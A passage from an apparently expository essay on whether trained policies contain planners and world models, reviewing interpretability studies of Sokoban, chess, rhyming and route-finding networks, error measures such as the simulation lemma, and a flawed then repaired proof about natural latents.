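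### Five possible criteria

The literature suggests several signs that a policy contains a planner:

- Its internal states represent future actions and their outcomes.
- It evaluates alternatives before it acts.
- Its plan changes when someone edits a predicted outcome.
- It performs better when it has more time to compute.
- It uses the same process for new goals.

Being able to decode a policy's future outputs is weak evidence of planning on its own. *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* (Hanna and Ameisen, 2026) gives the example of a model that outputs 0, 2, 4, 6 and so on. A decoder could probably predict many of its future outputs, but counting in twos requires no planning. In the corridor, a decoder can predict every future move of a policy that always goes left.

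People disagree about how much evaluation planning requires. *Planning in a recurrent neural network that plays Sokoban* (Taufeeque, Quirke et al., 2024) distinguishes a plan, which is a sequence of future actions, from search, which generates several plans, predicts their outcomes and selects the one with the highest value. *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning* (Bush, Chung et al., 2025) sets a standard in between: an agent plans if it forms plans, evaluates them by predicting their consequences, and lets them influence its actions. This seems the better standard for the agent structure problem, because a process that drafts one route, detects that a wall blocks it and repairs the route is using predictions to reach a goal, even if it never ranks two finished plans.

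Improving with more computation is neither necessary nor sufficient for a policy to contain a planner. The planner policy multiplies a few numbers and compares the results, so extra time doesn't help it. A table policy that reads its entries one by one, and acts at random if time runs out before it finds the right one, does better with more time.

### Copying a planner's answers

Suppose someone runs the planner policy on every goal on a list and stores each plan with its predicted chance of success. For the goal of reaching an end and returning, the entry is "keep going left, 0.8". A policy that follows these entries has internal states that represent future actions and their outcomes, and editing a stored plan changes what the policy does. But if someone changes the 0.8 to 0.1, the policy still goes left. It also has no entry for a goal outside the list.

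A larger table can pass the editing test too. Suppose the policy stores its two estimates at 8 bits each and has an entry for every pair of estimates and every goal, or 65,536 entries per goal. If someone lowers the left estimate from 0.8 to 0.5, the policy looks up a different entry and goes right, just as the planner policy would.

| Criterion | Planner policy | Entangled policy | Table of plans | Table with estimates |
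|---|---|---|---|---|
| Represents future actions and outcomes | yes | yes, briefly | yes | actions only |
| Evaluates alternatives | yes | yes | no | no |
| Plan responds to edited predictions | yes | yes, while the loop runs | no | yes |
| Improves with more computation | no | yes, until it converges | no | no |
| Handles new goals | yes | yes | no | no |

The entangled policy does surprisingly well because every round of its loop compares the two routes. Whether it contains a world model is debatable, but there is a good case that it contains a planner.

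Only the last criterion excludes both tables in principle without excluding the planner policy or requiring anyone to observe an evaluation. It also fits the conjecture best, because the conjecture assumes success at a wide variety of goals. But experiments on trained networks have tested this criterion the least.

### Plans in a Sokoban network

Some of the best evidence of a planner in a trained network comes from Sokoban, a puzzle in which a player pushes four boxes onto four targets on a small grid, and a careless push can make the level unsolvable. Bush and colleagues studied a network with three layers that each run three times before every move. The network learned from rewards, without a built-in world model or a planner's answers to copy.

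The researchers trained linear decoders to predict, for each square, the direction from which the player would next step onto it and the direction in which the player would next push a box off it. Either answer could be "never". The labels came from what the network went on to do. Each decoder received only the activations for one square and had 160 parameters, so it could hardly have solved the puzzle itself. These decoders did far better than similar ones given the board instead of the activations.

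Bush and colleagues then showed that the plans influence the network's actions by editing them. They built 25 levels with a short and a long path for the player, and 25 with a short and a long path for a box, and used each level in eight orientations. Their edits marked squares on the short path as "never" and pointed the first step towards the long one. Depending on the layer, the player took the long path in 90–99% of cases, compared with 28–34% after edits in random directions. The box took the long path in 56–81% of cases, compared with 4–32% after random edits.

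The evidence that the network evaluates plans is less systematic. In several examples, the decoded plan starts with an obvious route that doesn't work and then changes to a longer one that does. When the researchers made the player stand still for five moves, which gave the network 15 extra rounds of computation, the decoded plans became more accurate. The researchers also found sensible plans on some unfamiliar levels, such as those with extra boxes or with walls that appeared partway through.

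Taufeeque and colleagues tested a similar network on harder levels. Their decoder for box movements had an F1 score of 86.4 out of 100 (a measure that penalizes both missed moves and false predictions), and it predicted at least 90% of box moves 50 steps ahead. Edits were less reliable. Across 24,000 cases, an edit changed a box's direction as intended 49.3% of the time, or 82.5% when the researchers tried all three other directions and counted a success in any of them. Edits to the player's path worked only 7.1% of the time, though similar edits had worked over 90% of the time in Bush and colleagues' hand-built levels. Those levels had an alternative route readily available, and the edits covered the whole short route. Taufeeque and colleagues changed one square at a time, and they suspect that the activations for other squares still conflicted with the edit.

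The network usually ignored edits that would have left a box stuck against a wall, and it usually returned to a better plan when the editing stopped. We would expect this if predicted consequences constrain the plan, but contradictory activations might also explain it.

The evidence that extra computation helps is stronger. Six additional thinking steps at the start raised the success rate by 4.7%. Without them, the player sometimes walks in a circle before touching a box, despite a small penalty for every step. The decoded plan is worse than usual when a circle begins (an F1 score of 51, compared with 68 at other times), and it then improves faster than usual. Six forced thinking steps removed about 75% of the early circles. The network seems to have learned to walk in circles to get more time to plan.

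However, Taufeeque and colleagues found no sign that the network assigns values to competing plans and picks the best. They have low confidence in this result because the network might evaluate plans in a form their decoders missed.

A later study of such a network, *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels* (Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues, 2025), describes part of the mechanism. It found that some groups of activations store the direction in which a box will move from each square, and that the connections between these groups encode how each action changes a position. The network uses these connections to extend routes forwards from the boxes and backwards from the targets, and negative values at obstacles discourage routes through them.

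These studies support the claim that the network contains a planner if repairing a single plan counts as planning, but not if a planner must compare complete plans. They also don't show that the planner is general. The positions of the targets vary, and the network could solve some levels larger than any in training after the researchers replaced its output stage, but the goal is always to put boxes on targets. The studies didn't test other goals, such as keeping a box away from a target.

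### Look-ahead in chess

Jenner, Kapur and colleagues (2024), in *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network*, examined the network that proposes moves in the chess engine Leela Chess Zero. The engine normally combines this network with an explicit search program, but they studied the network alone. They selected about 22,500 puzzles that the network solved and a weaker version did not.

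In each puzzle, they replaced the activations for one square with those from a slightly altered board. The largest effects included that of the square where the player's own next move would land after the opponent's reply. Replacing its activations in one of the later layers would typically lower a 50% probability of choosing the correct first move to 13%. Apart from the altered square and the square where the first move lands, the most important other square had an effect equivalent to a fall from 50% to 37%. A decoder could identify the later move with 92% accuracy, compared with 15% on an untrained network.

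Another of their experiments comes close to editing a predicted outcome. It left the later move in place but blocked connections through which the network could compute that move's consequences. In 60% of the puzzles tested, this lowered the probability the network gave its top move by at least the equivalent of a drop from 50% to 18%. The network's choice of first move therefore seems to depend on the consequences of the later one.

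Jenner and colleagues call this look-ahead and say they didn't test whether the network compares different lines of play. *Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks* (Cruz, 2025) reports some evidence that the network considers several lines, and that it can process information about positions up to seven moves ahead. This is evidence that the network does more than represent future moves, but the evidence of evaluation is weaker than in Sokoban, and every test used the same goal of winning at chess.

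The chess network is also a real example of a policy that learned from a planner's outputs. An earlier version of the engine played games using search, and the network trained on the results. Memorizing individual positions can't explain the experiments, because looking up a move in a table doesn't require information about a later move. The network seems to have learned some of the process that generated its training data. So we can't tell whether a policy plans just from knowing where its answers came from.

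Look-ahead doesn't always determine the move. Sandmann, Lapuschkin and Samek (2025), in *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior*, read off the move each layer of the same network would choose. They collected 8,648 puzzles in which an intermediate layer preferred the correct move but the final output did not. On these puzzles, the tests for look-ahead gave similar results to those on solved puzzles, with somewhat smaller effects, and decoders identified the later move with up to 79% accuracy, compared with 90% on solved puzzles.

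Sandmann and colleagues gave the network the position after the correct move and the position after its own choice. In 97% of the puzzles, it rated the first as better for the player. They attribute the errors to a learned preference for safe play in the last layers. Adjusting the activations to reduce this preference recovered 71.7% of the correct moves. The network apparently contains a process that finds the right move but is overridden by something else. A definition of containment therefore has to state how often the planner must determine the action and which situations count.

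### Choosing a rhyme before writing the line

In a 2025 study in the Transformer Circuits Thread, researchers at the AI company Anthropic showed that Claude 3.5 Haiku sometimes chooses a rhyme before writing the line that ends with it, even though language models produce only one word, or piece of a word, at a time. Given the line "He saw a carrot and had to grab it", the model continued "His hunger was like a starving rabbit". Activity that represents "rabbit" was already present at the line break.

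Suppressing this activity changed the words leading up to the rhyme to suit "habit" instead. The researchers also inserted a representation of "rabbit" or "green" into 25 randomly chosen poems, and the model ended the line with the inserted word in 70% of cases. For the opening line "The silver moon casts its gentle light", inserting "green" produced "Upon the meadow's verdant green." These edits change the model's target word, and the model then changes the words leading up to it. This is better evidence of planning than a decoder alone could give, but it doesn't show that the model predicts how well each possible ending would work and chooses between them.

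Two studies from 2026 looked for the same ability in models with public parameters, with mostly negative results. Hanna and Ameisen distinguish forward planning, in which an internal representation causes a later word, from backward planning, in which it also causes earlier words that prepare for the later one. In a simple case, Qwen-3 models completed "Someone who handles financial records is". The model with 14 billion parameters correctly produced "an" over 80% of the time when the coming word, such as "accountant", required it. Suppressing the representation of the coming word made "an" less likely, which shows backward planning, but only over a distance of one word.

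Couplets were harder. Editing the rhyme at the end of the first line made the largest model tested produce the new rhyme about 40% of the time, compared with its normal rhyming accuracy of about 60%. To check whether the model had prepared for the new rhyme, Hanna and Ameisen removed the last word from lines written with and without the edit, and asked the model to finish both while still steering it towards that rhyme. It succeeded about equally often, so the edited lines did not lead up to the new rhyme any better than the originals. The models usually carried the sound of the rhyme forward without building the line around a particular word, with a few exceptions for short phrases such as "in the night".

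In *Where's the Plan?*, Ma and Rui (2026) tested three families of models with up to 70 billion parameters. In the largest model of each family, a linear decoder could predict the coming rhyme much better from the activations at the line break than from those at the words that followed. To see whether the models used this information, they replaced the activations at the line break with those from a poem with a different rhyme. In Gemma-3-27B, this redirected the rhyme in up to 63% of attempts, though the 95% confidence interval was wide (48–78%) because the test used only five pairs of poems. In the largest Qwen and Llama models, it had almost no effect. Those models continued to rely on the last word of the first line, so the information at the line break went unused, like the two numbers in the idle-model policy.

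These results make decoding studies hard to interpret on their own. *Large Language Models Can Take False First Steps at Inference-time Planning* (2026) reports that activations in two language models predict future outputs, with accuracy that falls sharply for outputs further ahead. It calls this planning, but by the standards above it is evidence only that the models represent future outputs. Even the Gemma result shows only that the model chooses the rhyme early and uses it. The tests on public models also don't settle what larger models do, particularly since Hanna and Ameisen found that planning improved with size.

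### One definition or two?

A planner has to use predictions, which is a reason to define the planner and the world model together. In the Sokoban network, for example, the connections that encode how an action changes a position also extend the plan, so editing them would change both a prediction and a step of planning. Bush and colleagues also had to drop the usual requirement that a planner have an explicit world model before they could ask whether the network plans.

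Checking for the model and the planner separately could also be misleading. Suppose a policy stores 0.8 and 0.6 but never reads them, and plans with 0.4 and 0.6 instead. It has an accurate model and a working planner, yet it goes right when it should go left. The conjecture surely means that the planner uses the model.

On the other hand, a policy often has a good model without a good planner, or the reverse. The idle-model policy has a model but no planner, and a policy with wrong estimates can plan perfectly from them. The errors also differ in kind, since a model's error is a distance between probabilities, while a planner's is a bad choice given those probabilities. With only a joint definition, we couldn't tell the two errors apart, and a theorem that established only a world model would establish nothing under that definition.

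The better option is to define each separately and add a requirement that connects them. The world model's accuracy can be judged against the environment. The planner can be judged against whatever predictions it receives. Let V_W(a, g) be the chance that a course of action a achieves the goal g if the predictions W are correct. A process is then a planner with shortfall η, over some range of predictions and goals, if the course a that it returns always satisfies

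V_W(a, g) ≥ (1 − η) × max V_W(a′, g),

where the maximum is over all available courses a′. This is the failure rate again, with the policy's own predictions in place of the environment. The policy that stores 0.4 and plans perfectly has a shortfall of zero, as it should. The policy that stores the correct numbers and picks the lower prediction does not. The connecting requirement is that the predictions W come from the part that counts as the world model.

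The table with an entry for every pair of estimates would still pass, so the range of predictions has to be too large for any table to cover. The corridor would be enough if each of its five positions had its own success probability for each of the two moves. Those ten estimates, at 8 bits each, could take 2^80, or about 10^24, different combinations. A policy of realistic size that chose well for all of them would have to calculate its answers in some way.

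This definition is hard to apply to the Sokoban network, because no one can vary all its predictions while keeping its planning process fixed. Some predictions can still vary separately, such as whether a wall blocks a particular square. The network could count as a planner over that narrower range if its rules of movement are treated as part of the planning process.

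## Which errors can a definition tolerate?

The shortfall η describes how badly a planner chooses with a single number, but a world model can fall short in several ways at once, and "approximately" covers all of them. This is one reason approximation keeps stopping attempts to formalize containment. Another is that errors may build up across a chain of approximate matches. If one system exactly mirrors a second, and the second exactly mirrors a third, the first mirrors the third, but when the matches are approximate, their errors may add up or grow faster than their sum. In *World model*, Dovetail expects the models in AI systems to be hierarchies of abstractions, so a chain could have many links.

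### Several tolerances in one word

Four imperfect versions of the planner policy illustrate different kinds of error. The first stores 0.75 instead of 0.8 for a move left, so its predictions are wrong. The second stores the right numbers for moves from the centre but none for moves from the ends, so its model has a gap in coverage. The third responds to 95% of edits as the idealized agent would, so the translation is imperfect. The fourth has some leakage between its model and the rest of the policy.

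A probability, a fraction of situations, a percentage of edits and a number of bits have no common unit. A definition with a single ε needs a rule for converting between them, and nobody has proposed one.

The same behavior can show different errors, depending on how we interpret the policy. Suppose the policy stores 0.7 for a move left. If our translation reads this number as 0.7, the prediction is off by 0.1, but if it adds 0.1, there is no prediction error. To choose between the translations, we have to see how the policy uses the number. If it prefers a lottery with a 75% chance of winning to a move left, it is treating the number as 0.7, so the first translation is right. A policy whose model omits holes might also have a separate reflex that turns it right whenever it sees one. We can say that the model has a gap, or we can count the reflex as part of the model and say that the model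 bypasses its interface.

For each kind of error, a definition must also specify whether it limits the average or the worst case. *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model* (Vafa, Chen and colleagues, 2024) illustrates the difference with a game in which players drop discs into seven columns until every column is full. Any column with space left is a legal move. A model that always gives each column a probability of 1/7 contains no information about the board. If each column can hold 1,000 discs, this model still predicts a legal move in more than 99% of positions. Its average error is therefore tiny, but when some columns are full, it gives them the same probability as the open ones.

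### A smaller error and a worse choice

Even prediction error alone can be misleading, because a model with smaller errors can lead to a worse choice. In the corridor, where the true probabilities are 0.8 and 0.6, suppose one model predicts 0.61 and 0.60, and another predicts 0.69 and 0.70. The first model's largest error is 0.19, and the second's is 0.11. For the goal of reaching an end and returning, the policy goes left with the first model, which is optimal. With the second, it goes right, which lowers its chance of success from 0.8 to 0.6.

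When a policy chooses between two routes by estimating each one's chance of success, its choice depends only on which estimate is larger. If the true probabilities differ by 0.2, the policy will choose the better route as long as both estimates are off by less than 0.1. In general, if both estimates are within e of the truth, choosing by them lowers the chance of success by at most 2e. Small errors can therefore cause only a small loss, and even large errors cause none if the better route still has the higher estimate.

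The second model, however, does better on bets about fifty attempts to move left. An accurate model switches to "at most k successes" at k = 40. The first model switches at 31 and gets nine bets wrong, while the second switches at 35 and gets five wrong. The first model's worst choice, at k = 31, wins about 0.25% of the time, and the second model's worst choice, at k = 35, wins about 6% of the time.

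One could measure a model's error by how much it reduces a planner's success over a list of goals. This ranks models sensibly for each list, but a model could be wildly wrong about anything the goals don't test and still count as perfect. The measure also depends on the planner, since the same wrong estimates may reduce one planner's success more than another's.

### Errors grow with the horizon

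Small errors in a model's one-step predictions can compound into large errors over a hundred steps. Michael Kearns and Satinder Singh proved an early version of the simulation lemma, a standard result in reinforcement learning that limits how fast the error grows. The lemma can be stated using total variation distance, the largest difference between the probabilities that two distributions give to the same event. For a single move in the corridor, this distance is the difference between the true and estimated chances of success.

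Suppose the model's distribution over next states is within ε of the true one for every state and action. Then for any fixed way of acting, the model's probability for any outcome over H steps is within Hε of the true probability. This is because we can run the environment and the model side by side and arrange their random choices so that, as long as they have agreed so far, they agree on the next step with probability at least 1 − ε. They then agree on all H steps with probability at least (1 − ε)^H, which is at least 1 − Hε.

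Suppose moving left in a corridor succeeds with probability 0.99, but the model's estimate is 0.98. The goal is to make a series of moves without a failure.

| Moves in a row | True chance | Model's prediction | Difference | Bound |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.99 | 0.98 | 0.01 | 0.01 |
| 10 | 0.90 | 0.82 | 0.09 | 0.10 |
| 50 | 0.61 | 0.36 | 0.24 | 0.50 |
| 100 | 0.37 | 0.13 | 0.23 | 1.00 |

If the policy could choose between a hundred moves in a row and a lottery with a 25% chance of winning, this model would make it choose the lottery, although the moves are more likely to succeed.

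When the policy earns a reward between 0 and 1 at every step, the errors accumulate faster. The expected reward at step t can be off by (t − 1)ε, so the total over H steps can be off by εH(H − 1)/2. With ε = 0.01, that is 0.45 out of a possible 10 after ten steps, and 49.5 out of 100 after a hundred. A policy that picks the plan with the highest predicted reward can lose up to twice as much, because its model's predictions may be too low for the best plan and too high for another.

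The lemma also shows a limit of the theorem behind the first view. That theorem's error bound shrinks only in proportion to 1/√n, but accurate predictions over n steps can require an error of order 1/n. With the error of 0.06 calculated earlier for a depth of 101, the lemma guarantees nothing over a hundred steps. So the recovered model is accurate for single steps, but the theorem doesn't guarantee that it can be used to plan for the same deep goals. The faster rate that Cifuentes proves, (log n)/n, is much closer to 1/n.

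The simulation lemma describes a worst case, and some models correct their own errors. In *From Kepler to Newton*, Liu, Sanborn and colleagues (2026) gave a transformer fifty positions of an orbiting planet and let it generate the next fifty, feeding each prediction back in. The first prediction was nearly right, but the errors built up quickly and often sent the planet into the sun or off to infinity. Adding a moderate amount of random noise to the past positions during training made the network better at handling deviations and greatly improved its long predictions. One-step error therefore doesn't determine how accurate a model is over a longer period, so a definition should state the horizon.

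### Good routes and a poor map

Near-perfect behaviour doesn't guarantee a good model, as Vafa and colleagues showed with networks trained on routes through Manhattan. Each route was a sequence giving the origin, the destination and then the direction of every move. The true map has 4,580 intersections and 9,846 streets, but the networks saw only the sequences. One network learned from shortest paths, another from shortest paths with slightly altered street lengths, and a third from random walks.

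The researchers devised two tests based on a theorem about finite automata. If two routes reach the same intersection and have the same destination, exactly the same continuations are legal after both. The compression score measures whether the network treats two such routes alike. If two routes lead to different states, some continuations are legal after one but not the other. The distinction score below is the share of those continuations that the network also treats as legal after only that one route. A perfect model scores 1 on both tests.

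| Training routes | Legal next turn (%) | Current intersection decoded (%) | Compression | Distinction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shortest paths | about 100 | 91 | 0.10 | 0.20 |
| Altered shortest paths | about 100 | 92 | 0.05 | 0.24 |
| Random walks | about 100 | 99 | 0.50 | 1.00 |

The first network found the true shortest path for 97% of new pairs of origin and destination. But when the researchers replaced 1% of its turns with the legal turn it ranked lowest, the share of valid routes fell from 99% to 66%, and with 10% replaced, it fell to 6%. The network trained on random walks still completed about half its routes when they replaced 75% of its turns.

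Vafa and colleagues also tried to draw the map implied by each network's routes. Their algorithm added a false street only when it couldn't otherwise fit a route, but the map for the random-walk network still contained streets labelled north-west that ran east, and many that would have to pass over others. When the researchers put random mistakes into correct routes at the network's error rate, the resulting map was much closer to the real one. They concluded that the network's map was incoherent.

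Beckmann, Queloz and Freitas (2026), in *World Modeling in Transformers*, examined the internals of the random-walk network and reached a different conclusion. They could identify 99.6% of intersections from its activations with at least 90% accuracy. To test the streets, they inserted the representation of an intersection, gave the network a move, and checked which intersection's representation grew most. The correct next intersection ranked first for 76.6% of streets and in the top five for 93.3%. Editing the network's representation of its position also changed its next move as it should.

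The researchers attribute most of the failures to the network losing track of its position. It stores thousands of intersections in overlapping directions, so signals for other intersections can overwhelm a weak signal for the true position. This happens mostly on unfamiliar routes, which were common in the test because its destinations were typically 32 moves away, compared with 9 in training. When the researchers kept reinforcing the correct position, the share of routes without an illegal move rose from 91.5% to 97.3%, and compression rose from 0.52 to 0.69.

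This is good evidence that the random-walk network has a reasonably accurate map but uses it unreliably. It also casts doubt on what the compression score measures, because the network placed both routes at the correct intersection in all 146 pairs that Beckmann and colleagues checked, including the 94 that failed the test. Training affects the score too. *Next-Latent Prediction Transformers Learn Compact World Models* (2025) reports a compression of 0.71 for a transformer that also learned to predict its own next internal state.

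The reply doesn't work for the other two networks, in which Beckmann and colleagues could identify only 12.7% and 17.1% of intersections with at least 90% accuracy. Both networks did represent the direction of the destination. The network that produced the best routes therefore had a poor map, and its success didn't carry over to detours.

These low figures don't necessarily contradict the 91% and 92% in the table, because the two studies used different decoders and counted differently. The figures in the table are averages over positions along the routes, while the low figures count only intersections that passed a threshold. A decoder that was right 89% of the time at every intersection would score 89% by the first method and zero by the second.

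### Accurate orbits without gravity

A year later, Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025), in *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, tested how networks learn new tasks. One of their environments is a line of five positions, much like the corridor except that moves never fail. They assigned each position a random label, 0 or 1, trained a network further on a few examples, and checked how it labelled other sequences of moves. A network that relies on position should give the same label to any two sequences that end in the same place. On a scale where 1 is perfect and 0 is uninformative, a transformer scored 0.48, although every move it predicted was legal. An LSTM scored 0.78.

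In the main experiment, a transformer with 109 million parameters learned from ten million simulated solar systems to predict each planet's next position. Its predictions were extremely accurate, with an R² above 0.9999. Newton's laws determine the next position from the planets' masses, relative positions and velocities, so the researchers trained the network further on simple functions of these quantities. After this training, it often gave similar answers for very different states and different answers for similar ones.

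They then trained the model to predict the force of gravity and searched for a formula that matched its predictions. The true force is proportional to the product of the two masses divided by the square of the distance. The search produced a different wrong formula for each of five samples of solar systems, and some of the formulas didn't include the distance. The same search recovered the correct law from a model that received the true state.

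Liu and colleagues trace part of the failure to how the network received its data. The original study divided each coordinate into 7,000 intervals and gave the network an unrelated symbol for each one, so it had to learn which intervals were neighbours. A linear decoder could recover the coordinates from the network's representations of these symbols with an R² of only about 0.86. Without a good map of space, a network can hardly calculate distances or the forces that depend on them.

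Liu and colleagues therefore trained transformers on the coordinates themselves, with noise. A network that saw up to 100 past positions represented the shape of the orbit with an R² of about 0.998 and the force with an R² of about 0.9. When a network saw only the last two positions, the R² was about 0.999 for the force and about 0.9 for the shape of the orbit. They describe the first as Kepler's model and the second as Newton's.

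A model can have almost no error within its range and still not cover many other cases. The Keplerian network made better long-range predictions than the Newtonian one, so a definition based on prediction error would rate its model more highly. But an ellipse describes only undisturbed orbits, whereas a law of force would also apply if something pushed the planet off course. Liu and colleagues suggest the Newtonian network would generalize better to such cases, though they didn't test this.

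The 2025 results are also hard to interpret because further training changes a network's parameters, so the tests measure what a network tends to learn next, not just what it contains now. Vafa and colleagues found that networks trained on Othello also made little use of the board in new tasks, although earlier editing experiments had shown that such a network uses the board to choose legal moves. When they trained networks to output the board, the boards were often wrong but still implied the correct legal moves. These boards would satisfy a definition that tolerates any error with no effect on the next move, but might not satisfy one that also rules out errors affecting later moves.

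### When approximation breaks a proof

Choosing the wrong measure of error can make a theorem false. This happened in work on natural latents, which Wentworth and David Lorell developed to find concepts that different agents can translate into one another. A latent is a variable that is not directly observed but helps explain what is. In *Natural Latents* (2025), a latent Λ is natural for two observations X₁ and X₂ if they are independent once Λ is known (mediation) and either one alone is enough to determine Λ (redundancy). The temperature of a gas in equilibrium is an example, because it can be measured in any large region, and the details of distant regions are independent once the temperature is known.

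The approximate version of mediation is I(X₁; X₂ | Λ) ≤ ε. Redundancy has two approximate versions:

- A deterministic natural latent is almost fixed by each observation, so H(Λ | X₁) and H(Λ | X₂) are at most ε.
- A stochastic natural latent may remain uncertain, but each observation must provide almost all the information about it that the two provide together. Formally, I(Λ; X₁ | X₂) and I(Λ; X₂ | X₁) are at most ε.

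Alfred Harwood illustrates the difference with biased coins, but corridors work equally well. Suppose 32 corridors are labelled in binary from 00000 to 11111, and the chance that a move left succeeds rises in equal steps from 0 in the first corridor to 1 in the last. In one of these corridors, a policy counts its successes in 200 moves left, then in another 200. Given the label, the two counts are independent. They provide similar information about the label, but neither reliably determines its last digit, because neighbouring corridors are too alike. Either count is usually enough to determine the first digit, so the first digit comes closer to being deterministic than the full label does. But it is a poor mediator, because even among corridors whose labels start with 0, a low count in the first 200 moves suggests a low count in the next 200.

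Wentworth and Lorell conjectured that whenever a stochastic natural latent exists, a deterministic one with comparable error also exists. They later published a proof that relied on a claim from *Resampling Conserves Redundancy (Approximately)*. Suppose Λ satisfies both stochastic redundancy conditions to within ε, and we replace it with Λ′, a random guess at Λ drawn from its distribution given X₂ alone. Λ′ satisfies one condition exactly, because X₁ adds no information about Λ′ once X₂ is known. The paper claimed that Λ′ satisfies the other condition to within 9ε.

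The proof first diluted Λ so that it was usually blank. This reduced all the errors by the same factor, so it was enough to prove the claim for tiny errors. For those, the proof replaced the Kullback–Leibler divergence with an ordinary squared distance and applied the geometry of triangles.

In *Small Steps Towards Proving Stochastic → Deterministic Natural Latent*, Alfred Harwood and Jeremy Gillen describe how they found the flaw while working through the proof. The replacement is accurate only if the ratio of the two probabilities being compared is close to 1. Dilution shrinks both probabilities by the same factor, so it reduces their difference without changing their ratio. For example, 0.2 and 0.1 become 0.0002 and 0.0001, and the first is still twice the second.

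They also found a counterexample in which the error grew more than tenfold. In further examples the ratio was arbitrarily large, so no constant could replace the 9. Some of these examples involve probabilities as small as 10⁻⁹⁰, and both pairs of researchers had at first dismissed similar results as rounding errors. Wentworth and Lorell accepted the objection and at one point thought it more than 80% likely to be fatal to a large part of their theory.

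A related result does hold. If we change the original distribution to satisfy one redundancy condition and then the other, its divergence from the final distribution is at most the sum of the two original errors. This result weights errors by the original probabilities, whereas the false claim weighted them by the probabilities after resampling. The simulation lemma avoids this problem because total variation distance satisfies the triangle inequality, which says that the distance from A to C is at most the distance from A to B plus the distance from B to C. The Kullback–Leibler divergence doesn't satisfy this inequality, so we can't assume that small errors stay small when combined.

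Harwood and Gillen kept looking for another way to prove the conjecture. A later update in *Alfred Harwood's Shortform* describes two simple deterministic latents that are always available. One copies X₁, which makes mediation exact and leaves a redundancy error of H(X₁ | X₂). This error is small if the observations almost determine each other. The other latent is constant, which makes redundancy exact and leaves a mediation error of I(X₁; X₂). This error is small if the observations are nearly independent. In numerical tests on several families of distributions, the best deterministic latent had at most about twice the total error of the best stochastic one.

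The conjecture now appears to be right, although the resampling claim is still false. In a note added to *(∃ Stochastic Natural Latent) Implies (∃ Deterministic Natural Latent)*, the post with the original proof, Wentworth and Lorell say they couldn't repair the invalid step but found a new proof a year later.

### Threshold, degree or limit

Once a definition has specified its errors and how to measure them, it could treat containment as a threshold, a degree or a limit.

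Under a threshold definition, a policy contains a model if every error is below a stated value, so a proof needs explicit constants. In the corridor, for example, errors below 0.1 guarantee the right route for the simple goal. By the first view's theorem, a deterministic policy with a failure rate of at most 0.1 on all goals up to depth 55 yields a model with errors below 0.1. But thresholds are somewhat arbitrary, and errors can add up. If A matches B to within 0.1 and B matches C to within 0.1, A may differ from C by 0.2.

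If a definition assigns a degree, even a poor model receives some credit, which suits cases like the entangled policy. But a single score requires deciding how to weigh different kinds of error against each other, and a proof has to bound that score for every policy that meets its premise, however strange. Results from the taxi networks suggest using several scores instead. Beckmann and colleagues separately measured the networks' representations of the map, position and direction, and found that these developed at different times during training. With several scores, a theorem would have to bound each one, and some policies would be impossible to rank against each other. In *Towards a formalization of the agent structure problem*, Altair also mentions the weaker option of proving only that policies that do better than average have some agent structure. That would require a meaningful zero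 on the scale, but no exact values above it.

A limit is the least demanding in one respect, because it needs no constants. The errors only have to vanish as the requirements become stricter, as in the theorem Altair hopes for. But a limit alone implies nothing about any particular policy, because it doesn't establish how strict the requirements must be before the error is small.

A proof must also specify which quantities change and how because, as Altair notes, a limit in several variables may depend on the path taken. The first view's error bound goes to zero as the goals become deeper with the failure rate δ fixed, but not as δ goes to zero with the depth n fixed, so even a perfect policy needn't reveal an exact model. If δ rises towards 1 as n grows, with (n − 1)(1 − δ) fixed at 1, the bound for a move left never falls below 0.57.
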